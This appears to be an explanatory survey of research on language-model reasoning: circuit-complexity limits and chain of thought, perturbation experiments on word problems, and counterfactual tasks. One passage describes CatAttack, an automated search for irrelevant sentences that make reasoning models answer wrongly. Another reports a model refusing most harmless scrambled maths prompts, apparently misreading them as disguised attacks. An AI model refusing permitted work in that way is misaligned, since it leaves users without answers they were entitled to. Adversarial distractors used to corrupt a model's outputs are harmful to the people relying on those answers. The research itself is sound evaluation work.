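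Another example is graph connectivity, such as deciding from a list of direct flights whether you can get from Lisbon to Osaka with any number of changes. If every flight also runs in the opposite direction, this problem is complete for L, the class of problems that a computer can solve using working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. L contains NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, connectivity lies outside TC0 as well.

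These limits depend on the conjecture. As Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Two results reported that autumn went against expert opinion on similar questions. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long a basic problem of logic takes to solve. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reported that independent researchers were still examining the result. In November, the company's models proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that colleagues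 had often been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Neither result bears directly on TC0 and NC1, but they are a reason to remember that the limits are conditional.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth because the whole network runs again for each new token. A model that writes t tokens goes through its layers about t times in succession. In the cup example, the model could write the order of the cups after every swap, as in the table. Each line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers can compute it.

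How much this helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n:

| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Five cups, and anything else a machine with finitely many states can do |
| A fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

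P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length. The last two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). They placed the logarithmic case within L. The tighter bound in the table comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

A chain of thought of logarithmic length adds little because there are few possible chains. With two possible tokens, there are only n chains of length log₂ n, so a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written.

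Polynomially many runs of a transformer can't solve problems outside P, because a computer can carry out each run in polynomial time. In the other direction, a transformer can solve any problem in P by imitating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol under the machine's head, it adds up the past movements to get the current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads off what the machine wrote. The number of runs is a fixed power of n, which can still be enormous, and Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

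This construction relies on some idealisations. Each number may have up to c log(n + t) bits, where t is the number of written steps. Attention is saturated, meaning each attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer) divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every visible position at least a little weight. The construction also stops a position from attending to itself and uses a slightly more flexible version of the step that rescales vectors. The limits on what a chain can achieve hold without the last three idealisations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that when each number has a fixed number of bits, T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, if the vectors get longer as the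 input does.

Many short chains of thought can't always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of graph connectivity in which a starting point is linked to exactly one of two targets, so guessing is right half the time. If TC0 does not contain all of L, one chain of polynomial length solves the problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing.

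They also analysed a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point in a graph. The graph consists of two separate paths of length L, and the task is to find which target lies on the same path as the start. L − 1 look-ups are always enough, but any method that makes at most (L − 2)/2 look-ups is right exactly half the time. For paths of length 100, 99 look-ups guarantee a correct answer, but a method limited to 49 does no better than guessing, even if it votes over many attempts.

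### How many steps particular problems need

A linear number of steps is enough for the five cups, but fewer might also be enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds on the number of steps needed, without relying on any unproved conjecture. But their proofs assume a stricter idealisation, unique hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the position with the highest score.

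Their simplest case is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They prove that any chain of thought for parity has length Ω(N). This means that for a given number of layers and heads, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large enough N, some N-bit input needs a chain of at least cN tokens. The obvious chain, which writes the running parity after each bit, is therefore as short as possible up to a constant factor.

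The bound is not obvious, because although a head takes information from only one position, the choice of position can depend on the entire input. For example, a single head can decide whether all the bits are 1 by looking for a 0, without any chain. The proof shows that if the chain were much shorter than the input, we could fix some input bits so that they draw every head's attention and determine the model's answer, while many other bits remain free. A model that computes parity cannot allow this, since flipping any free bit changes the correct answer.

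| Problem | Steps needed, at least | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | proportional to N | proportional to N |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | proportional to N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | proportional to N | proportional to N |
| Whether a route exists in a directed graph with E edges and V points | proportional to E log V | proportional to E log V |

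The multiplication method taught in school takes about N² steps, so most people would write a much longer chain than the shortest one known.

Amiri and colleagues also considered chains made only of dots, which give a transformer more positions to compute with but no intermediate results to read. In their model, no polynomial-length chain of dots is enough to compute parity. When they trained small transformers on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, the full chain worked. Chains that kept only every k-th running parity worked up to about k = 3, and dots helped much less.

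These bounds all concern the worst case, and a different kind of attention might allow shorter chains. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether any realistic kind does so in a way that models can learn through training. If none does, there is a limit to how much money developers can save on problems like these by training models to write shorter chains.

### Expressible, learned and used

Parity is in TC0, and there are known weights for a softmax transformer that compute it with no chain at all. In practice, transformers trained to give the parity of long strings at once fail to learn it. People often run together three claims that this example separates:

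1. Some setting of the weights computes the function.
2. Training finds such a setting.
3. A deployed model computes the function in that way when it answers a question.

Almost all the theorems so far concern the first claim. A proof that no weights can compute a function also rules out the other two claims, but a proof that suitable weights exist leaves them open. Earlier work described by Amiri and colleagues explains why training fails to find the weights for parity. Every bit affects the answer, and on long inputs a transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely tuned that a small change ruins the result. Training rarely settles on such weights. With a chain of thought, each step depends on only a few tokens, so the problem largely disappears.

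Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) address the second claim in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. They study a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The model's task is to start from a known state and apply a list of actions, writing the new state after each one. They prove that the model learns to do this even when the actions are permutations of five or more objects, a problem beyond TC0 if the usual conjecture holds.

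They also study length generalisation, which is whether a model trained on short lists of actions can handle longer ones, and find that it depends on the type of action. Turning a dial with six positions is an easy case, because only one turn leads from any given position to any other. In this case, after training on lists of one and two actions, the model can handle lists up to length d^c, where d is the number of different tokens and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With permutations, the theorem guarantees only that the model can handle lists twice as long as those it was trained on.

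The difference comes from a shortcut. Of the 120 permutations of five cups, 24 move a cup from position 1 to position 3, so a model that looks up the wrong permutation in the list will often still write the right next position. Training therefore doesn't teach it to look only at the right permutation. This does little harm in short lists, but longer lists contain more wrong permutations, which eventually outweigh the right one. Huang and colleagues prove that a model can overcome this by training on its own answers, with each round doubling the length it can handle.

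This guarantee applies to a much simpler system than a commercial language model. The network has one layer and no information about the order of its input, and most of its attention weights stay at zero throughout training. Training adjusts the feed-forward part first and then the attention. Accuracy is the probability of getting the next step right when all the earlier steps are correct. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find a step-by-step method, and gives a reason the method may fail on longer problems. It does not establish whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's training finds such a method.

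No theorem of this kind establishes the third claim. A model whose weights could follow the cups step by step may still guess from the last few swaps, or it may write out the steps but base its answer on something else. Finding out how it reaches its answer requires experiments on the model, such as editing its written steps to see whether its answer changes.

### From the theorems to a particular model

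If TC0 and NC1 differ, no prompt removes the need for written steps in problems like the five cups, because a prompt adds input but not layers. This applies to hints, worked examples, and instructions to think carefully but write only the answer. Whether the model answers correctly then functionally depends, in the sense used earlier, on how many steps it may write, at least for long enough lists.

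The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can't be used to predict the length at which a given model will fail. They allow a transformer to solve every problem up to some large size. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 20 layers would be enough for a million swaps. But a real model might fail at ten swaps because it never learned a good method. Researchers have to measure where a model fails by testing it on longer and longer problems, as "Faith and Fate" did in 2023.

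The theorems don't conflict with the proofs of autumn 2026, because the theorems concern methods that must work for infinite families of inputs, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a single question. The models that worked on such questions also wrote at great length, which the theorems allow for.

The bounds also depend on the architecture. In a looped transformer, the output of the layers goes back in as input, so the network can repeat its computation without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of loops corresponds to a circuit's depth, while the number of written steps corresponds to its number of gates. A looped transformer could therefore use the pairing method to follow the five cups in a number of loops proportional to log n. Without knowing whether a commercial model loops its layers, we can't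 tell which theorem applies to it.

None of these theorems covers a model that runs code. Such a model can write a short program that applies the swaps in order, and an ordinary computer then performs a million steps instead of the transformer. If the program can read the swaps from a file, it can be the same length for a million swaps as for six, but if the model has to copy the swaps into the program, the number of tokens it writes still grows with the length of the list.

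## Experiments that change wording, numbers or irrelevant details

To find out which method a model uses, we can take a problem that it solves and write further versions that the same procedure solves. Mark's 12 trees become Omar's 14, or the remark about the house disappears, and the solver still only has to add two numbers. If the model starts to go wrong, its answers depend on something that the procedure doesn't use. (Altering a familiar problem so that its usual answer no longer holds is a different kind of experiment, because the solver then needs a new procedure.)

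A fall in accuracy shows that a given model, under given settings, depends on the feature that changed, but it doesn't show why. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, an added remark can make the question ambiguous, scrambled text has to be decoded, and a model may refuse a prompt that looks strange. Most disputes about these experiments are over whether such a side effect explains the result.

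### A causal graph for word problems

Stolfo and colleagues separated these influences with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operations O and the numbers N together determine the correct result G, while the surface wording S does not affect it. If a model works the problem out, O and N influence its answer R only through G. A direct arrow from S or N to R represents an influence that should not exist.

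| Path | Should it exist? | A change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| N → G → R | Yes | 12 + 13 becomes 20 + 31 |
| N → R | No | 12 + 13 becomes 11 + 14 |
| O → G → R | Yes | The story calls for subtraction instead of addition |
| S → R | No | A different story calls for the same sum |

Drawing new numbers at random gives the total effect of N, which combines the first two paths. To get the direct effect, the experimenter draws only numbers that leave the correct result as it was:

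total effect = average of d(P, P′) over all new numbers

direct effect = average of d(P, P′) over new numbers with the same correct result

P and P′ are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer before and after the change, and d measures how far apart they are. If d records only whether the top answer changed, a model that always adds correctly has a total effect close to 1 and a direct effect of 0. A model that picks a new number at random for every prompt scores close to 1 on both, so the difference between the two effects matters more than the size of either.

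Stolfo and colleagues applied this method to thirteen GPT models, using 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, changing the numbers affected the probabilities about 1,000 times as much when the result also changed as when it stayed the same. Yet the model's top answer changed almost as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed. The model had learned to shift probability towards the right result, but not enough to reliably make it the top answer.

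OpenAI's Davinci-003, from 2022, did much better on problems with two numbers, where only 17% of the changes that left the correct result the same altered its answer. With three numbers, 87% did. This result is for a 2022 model that had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. A model that can write down the first sum before doing the second may not have this limit.

### Necessity and sufficiency

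González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, use two quantities from the theory of causation to measure separately whether a condition is needed for a conclusion and whether it is enough to produce it. An average effect doesn't show either. Let X be a condition and Y a conclusion, each either true or false.

- The probability of necessity (PN) looks at cases where X and Y are both true. It is the chance that Y would have been false if X had been false.
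- The probability of sufficiency (PS) looks at cases where both are false. It is the chance that Y would have been true if X had been true.

The main example uses the numbers from 1 to 400, where X is "divisible by 3" and Y is "divisible by 6". Both are true for 66 numbers. None of these would be divisible by 6 if it weren't divisible by 3, so PN = 66/66 = 1. Both are false for 267 numbers. If these were divisible by 3 but otherwise unchanged, the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so PS = 134/267, or about 0.50.

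In the test, a model answers the ordinary question about each number, then answers it again assuming that the number is divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505, very close to the true values. In a smaller trial with the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5-turbo got almost all the ordinary questions right but more than a quarter of the hypothetical ones wrong.

A model can match both values without reasoning correctly. If it wrongly said yes to ten odd numbers and no to ten even ones, the errors would cancel out and its PS would be exactly right. The hypothetical questions also have impossible premises, since 10 could not be divisible by 3 and still be 10, and a model may answer wrongly because it fails to identify what to hold fixed.

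PN and PS give a clear standard for word problems. A premise that the solution needs has a PN of 1, so a model should stop giving the answer when the premise is removed. An irrelevant remark has a PN and a PS of 0, so adding or removing it should not change the answer.

### GSM-Symbolic and the role of chance

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this type, reported in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 questions. They then tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples and asking it to solve the problem step by step. In a further version, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

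| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on the 50 new sets | Standard deviation across the sets | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 2.9 | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted how much scores varied between question sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

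In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov questioned the statistics. A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of a model's true accuracy. If the model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score, the typical distance between the score and p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 questions at 95% accuracy, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. Two equally difficult sets of questions could therefore easily give scores of 93% and 97%.

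At Gemma2's 79.1%, the standard error is 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 random results typically lie about 4.5 standard errors apart, so chance alone would produce a gap of around 18 points, larger than the one Apple found. This estimate is too high because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always solves 79 templates and always fails 21 would show no variation, and real models lie between that case and one where all questions are equally hard.

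In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues objected to treating a correct answer as a matter of chance. They argued that if a solver understands a question, changing the names in it should never change whether the answer is right. They showed that Gemma2-9b often got questions wrong after the names were changed, even though it had solved the originals.

I think both sides have a point, because they are asking about different things.

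For most single models, 100 original questions are too few to determine statistically whether the average really fell. But showing that a model is not invariant doesn't require a statistical test. If it solves a question about Sophie and fails the same question about Omar, its answer depends on the name, even if the overall spread looks ordinary. A consistency score for each template, like the family pass^4 in Humanity's First Exam, would measure invariance directly.

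Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference between scores on the original and new questions for 21 of the 25 models. (By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.) Three models did worse on the new questions and one, Llama3-8b, did better. Two of these four results rest on doubtful figures. Apple's table gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-trained version the same average and spread on the new questions, although they score 61% and 74% on the originals. Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version also have matching figures on the new questions, so someone may have copied a row.

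Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this problem by rerunning 20 of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). They gave each template its own level of difficulty and estimated how much the odds of a correct answer changed in the new versions. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests at the 5% level, so the effect is probably real for several of these models. The other twelve may also have changed by a few points, since an experiment with 100 templates can miss a small effect.

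### Harder numbers

The new questions also contained larger numbers. In the template Apple printed as its example, the total number of toys must be between 100 and 500, but the original problem has 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths. They estimated that it would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

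Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic differently, by extracting the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. For a solution with four equations, this would lower the chance of getting them all right from about 95.7% to 93.4%, so arithmetic would explain only 2 or 3 points of the model's 8-point fall.

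The importance of arithmetic therefore seems to vary between models, and Długosz and colleagues found the same. When they added the size of the numbers to their analysis, the difference between old and new questions was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. They also changed the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2 no longer had trouble with the new versions when it could write a short Python program to do the calculation, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when the examples began by listing the given quantities, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to.

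For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the effect appeared only with the original prompt, and large numbers didn't explain it. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned in training, but acknowledge that high sensitivity to the prompt's format would produce the same results. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent.

If we change a number in a problem, the specific wrong answer a model gives can help distinguish memory from bad arithmetic. A model that remembers the original problem should keep giving the original answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, using models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They selected school problems that a model could solve without writing any steps in at least one of ten attempts, then either changed one number or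 paraphrased the text.

| Largest model (32 billion parameters), English | No written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer still appears after a number changes | 32% | 20% |
| Correct answer appears after a paraphrase | 81% | 99% |

Each figure counts a problem if the answer appeared in any of ten attempts. About 10% of the number changes did not alter the correct answer, so even a perfect solver would have scored about 10% in the first row. When the model wrote out its steps, rewording a problem had almost no effect on its answers. It usually changed its answer when new numbers required it, but not always, and a test using only paraphrases would have missed those errors.

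### Details that might matter

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the large drops in the last column of Apple's results were statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

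Other problems in the set are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the donation as irrelevant, which makes the answer $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items before comparing the costs and answered $39. A person might well do the same, assuming that the donation was mentioned for a reason.

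*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of these clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little for the test to distinguish from no change.

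GPT-4o was also in Apple's study, so its recovery can't be due to progress in models since 2024. The choice of clauses must have made the difference, which supports the ambiguity explanation. But if a clause misleads one language model, another may well label it relevant, so GPT-5.5 could have removed clauses that would mislead models but not people. Human judges would provide a better check. A second auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the result was the same with its selection.

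Ambiguity can't explain every case. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues used a method called CatAttack to search automatically for sentences that would mislead DeepSeek V3 when added to a mathematics problem, then tried them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would be a doubling, so a serious failure of invariance can still affect few answers. Because the search looks for the most harmful sentences, an ordinary irrelevant remark would probably cause fewer errors.

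### A premise that is missing

Removing a necessary premise from a problem tests sensitivity. If the problem says only that Mark has 12 trees and plants some more, the total can't be determined, and the right response is to point out that information is missing. A model that answers "25" has either reproduced the answer to the original problem or made up a number.

In *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Chenrui Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote much longer responses when a question was missing a premise, often without concluding that it had no answer. Models without special training for reasoning gave shorter responses and recognised the problem more often. Training may be part of the reason. If every training problem has a solution and the reward depends on finding it, a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved. If so, developers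 could change this behaviour by including unsolvable problems in training, and the result for early 2025 models may not hold for later ones.

A program that looks only for a final number can't score such a test correctly, because the right response is to point out the missing information. Scoring also has to distinguish justified assumptions, such as that a week has seven days, from unjustified ones, such as that Mark planted 13 trees.

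### Scrambled text

Changing only how a problem's text appears can avoid both harder arithmetic and ambiguity. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. A short program can reverse each transformation exactly, and the prompt included an explanation of the rule for all but the double negations.

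| Type | Transformations | What happens to "Mark has 12 trees" |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Double negations; words redefined as their opposites; words in meaningless wrappers | "Mark has not not 12 trees" |
| Mixing | A second problem interleaved by line, word or character | Every other word or character belongs to another problem |
| Reversal | Order of sentences, order of words, or letters within words | "kraM sah 21 seert" |
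| Grid | Zigzag across rows; around a rectangle; back and forth along rows; up and down columns | "Mark has" on one row, "seert 21" on the next |

The April 2026 benchmark covers eight models. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five open-weight models, average losses reached about 54%, with Qwen3-30B losing 47%. All the models handled substitutions fairly well. The open-weight models did worst on reversals and grids, and Qwen3 solved nothing when the characters of two problems alternated.

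These failures may come far more from difficulty reading the text than from difficulty with the mathematics. Scrambling the letters breaks up words that a model normally reads as single tokens, leaving unfamiliar fragments. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns, which requires collecting letters from different rows.

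Decoding also uses tokens. Golikov and colleagues stopped each attempt at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished attempts as wrong. When Nemotron-7B had to read text arranged around a rectangle, it wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got no problems right. Many of its attempts must therefore have reached or come close to the limit. Asking a model only to write out the decoded problem would show how many of its failures happened before it started on the mathematics.

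### Refusals

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open-weight models, but because it refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules, since people do disguise forbidden requests this way.

A refusal is not a reasoning error, because the model has not offered a solution. If a model refuses a fraction q of the prompts and solves a fraction a of the rest, its score is (1 − q) × a. With a = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the score is 47.5%, even though the model solves 95% of the problems it attempts. Reporting q and a separately would distinguish refusals from wrong answers, but a might still overstate the model's ability if the prompts it refused were also the hardest to decode.

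The refusals are still a failure of invariance, and they leave someone who needed an answer no better off than a wrong answer would. They suggest that the model will decline harmless requests that look like disguised harmful ones, not that it will make mistakes in mathematics. A change to the filter could remove this behaviour without changing how the model reasons.

### Several problems in one context

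Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, in their normal form so that no decoding was needed, and scored only the last. The scored problem is the same whether it comes first or fourth, so any drop in accuracy depends on what comes before it, including the model's own working on the earlier problems. Accuracy fell for all the open-weight models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The proprietary models were less affected, but the researchers tested them only on single problems and on sequences of four.

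To look for a cause, Golikov and colleagues measured where some of the open-weight models directed their attention while solving the last problem. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the earlier problems and their solutions. They conclude that the earlier text dilutes attention and that this is a structural limitation of the standard model design.

The measurements don't establish that attention to earlier text lowers accuracy, because nobody reduced that attention to see whether accuracy recovered. Some attempts also reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, partly because the earlier solutions counted toward it. A stronger test would give the model a fresh allowance of tokens just before it starts the last problem, and compare its accuracy with the earlier working kept and deleted. If accuracy recovered only when the earlier working was deleted, that working would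 be the cause of the drop.

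## Experiments with altered versions of familiar problems

A model that recognises a famous problem can usually answer a reworded version from memory, because the remembered answer is still right. To distinguish recall from reasoning, experimenters change the problem so that its well-known answer or rule no longer applies. The model should then give the new answer if it works the problem out, and the famous one if it follows what it has seen most often.

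### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method. They write a task as f_w(x), where f is the procedure, x is the input and w is the conditions under which the procedure runs. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w is the number base, which is ten in nearly all text. A model that has learned addition in general should still add correctly when the base changes, but one that has only learned what sums look like in base 10 should not.

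Base 9 has no digit for nine, and its columns are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. To add 27 and 62:

1. 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in the third column, which gives 100.

We can check this in base 10, where the two numbers are 25 and 56 and their sum is 81. A model that ignores the change of base answers 89.

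Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023 on 11 tasks. Besides addition, the tasks included running programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list positions from 1, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse under the changed conditions, with or without a chain of thought, and their accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

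A model might fail only because it missed the instruction, so each task came with an easier question about the new conditions. For base 9, the model had to name the number after a given one (after 18 comes 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the task itself.

All four models did better at addition in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to ten, but bases 8 and 16 are more common in text because programmers use them. For addition, then, a base's frequency in text mattered more than its closeness to ten.

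### Probable tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave a reason to expect this. Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that three probabilities would affect accuracy even on tasks where chance should play no part:

- **Task probability** is how often the task appears in text.
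- **Output probability** is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- **Input probability** is how likely the material in the question is as a piece of text. They expected this to matter least.

The argument for output probability uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one sentence fits the letters of a cipher, so the first factor determines the answer. But if a model estimates that factor imperfectly, other sentences remain possible. Suppose the model's estimate favours the right sentence over a wrong one by nine to one, but the wrong one is twenty times as common in text. The product then favours the wrong sentence by twenty to nine. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this multiplication, not that they actually do it.

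A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". The same method undoes every shift, but people mostly use three of the 25 possible shifts. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It stayed below 3% on all 22 uncommon shifts. The difficulty of the shifts themselves can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with 2 than with both 1 and 3.

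McCoy and colleagues varied output probability by keeping the shift at 13 and changing the hidden sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sequences of words in scrambled order. Its errors tended towards more probable text, such as changing the invented name "Annathon" to "Annabeth". Input probability had a weaker effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences and 11% of unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

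Task probability mattered well beyond ciphers:

| Common task | GPT-4 | Rare task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Reversing the sorting order made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy when both directions were familiar. It scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, and the two orders are mentioned about equally often in text. This is evidence against the explanation that sorting in reverse is simply harder.

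In these experiments, researchers asked models to answer straight away. McCoy and colleagues defend this by saying they claim only that one task is harder for a model than another, not that the model can't do the harder one.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1-preview. Accuracy on the cipher still depended on output probability, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Task probability seemed to have no effect at first, as o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks, but a gap appeared when the tasks were harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order.

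The model formed acronyms with 100% accuracy from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters. A near-perfect score can therefore hide that a task is harder for the model, and limiting its tokens could bring the errors back.

In a test reported in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly doubted its answer in its chain of thought because the decoded text made no sense in English. It also failed to encode a text with a shift of 3. These are individual outputs, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes measuring a model's preference for certain shifts more directly, by asking it which shift produced a text that gives no evidence for any of them and recording which ones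 it favors.

### Conclusions that sound true

In logic problems, the familiar answer can be a belief about the world. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the subject. From "all students read" and "some readers write essays", it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" leaves the logic unchanged, but people reject the second argument much more readily because its conclusion sounds false, which psychologists call a content effect.

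In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. On three-line arguments like the one above, people and all the models answered more accurately when logic and belief agreed. They mostly accepted believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. On a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", agreement between logic and belief had no significant effect on the accuracy of either people or models.

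The third task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, people and three of the five models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two models showed weaker evidence of the same effect.

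Content effects have since become very small in some models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 82.0% when they agreed and 35.2% when they conflicted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 98.6%. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 28 points lower when they conflicted, so a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

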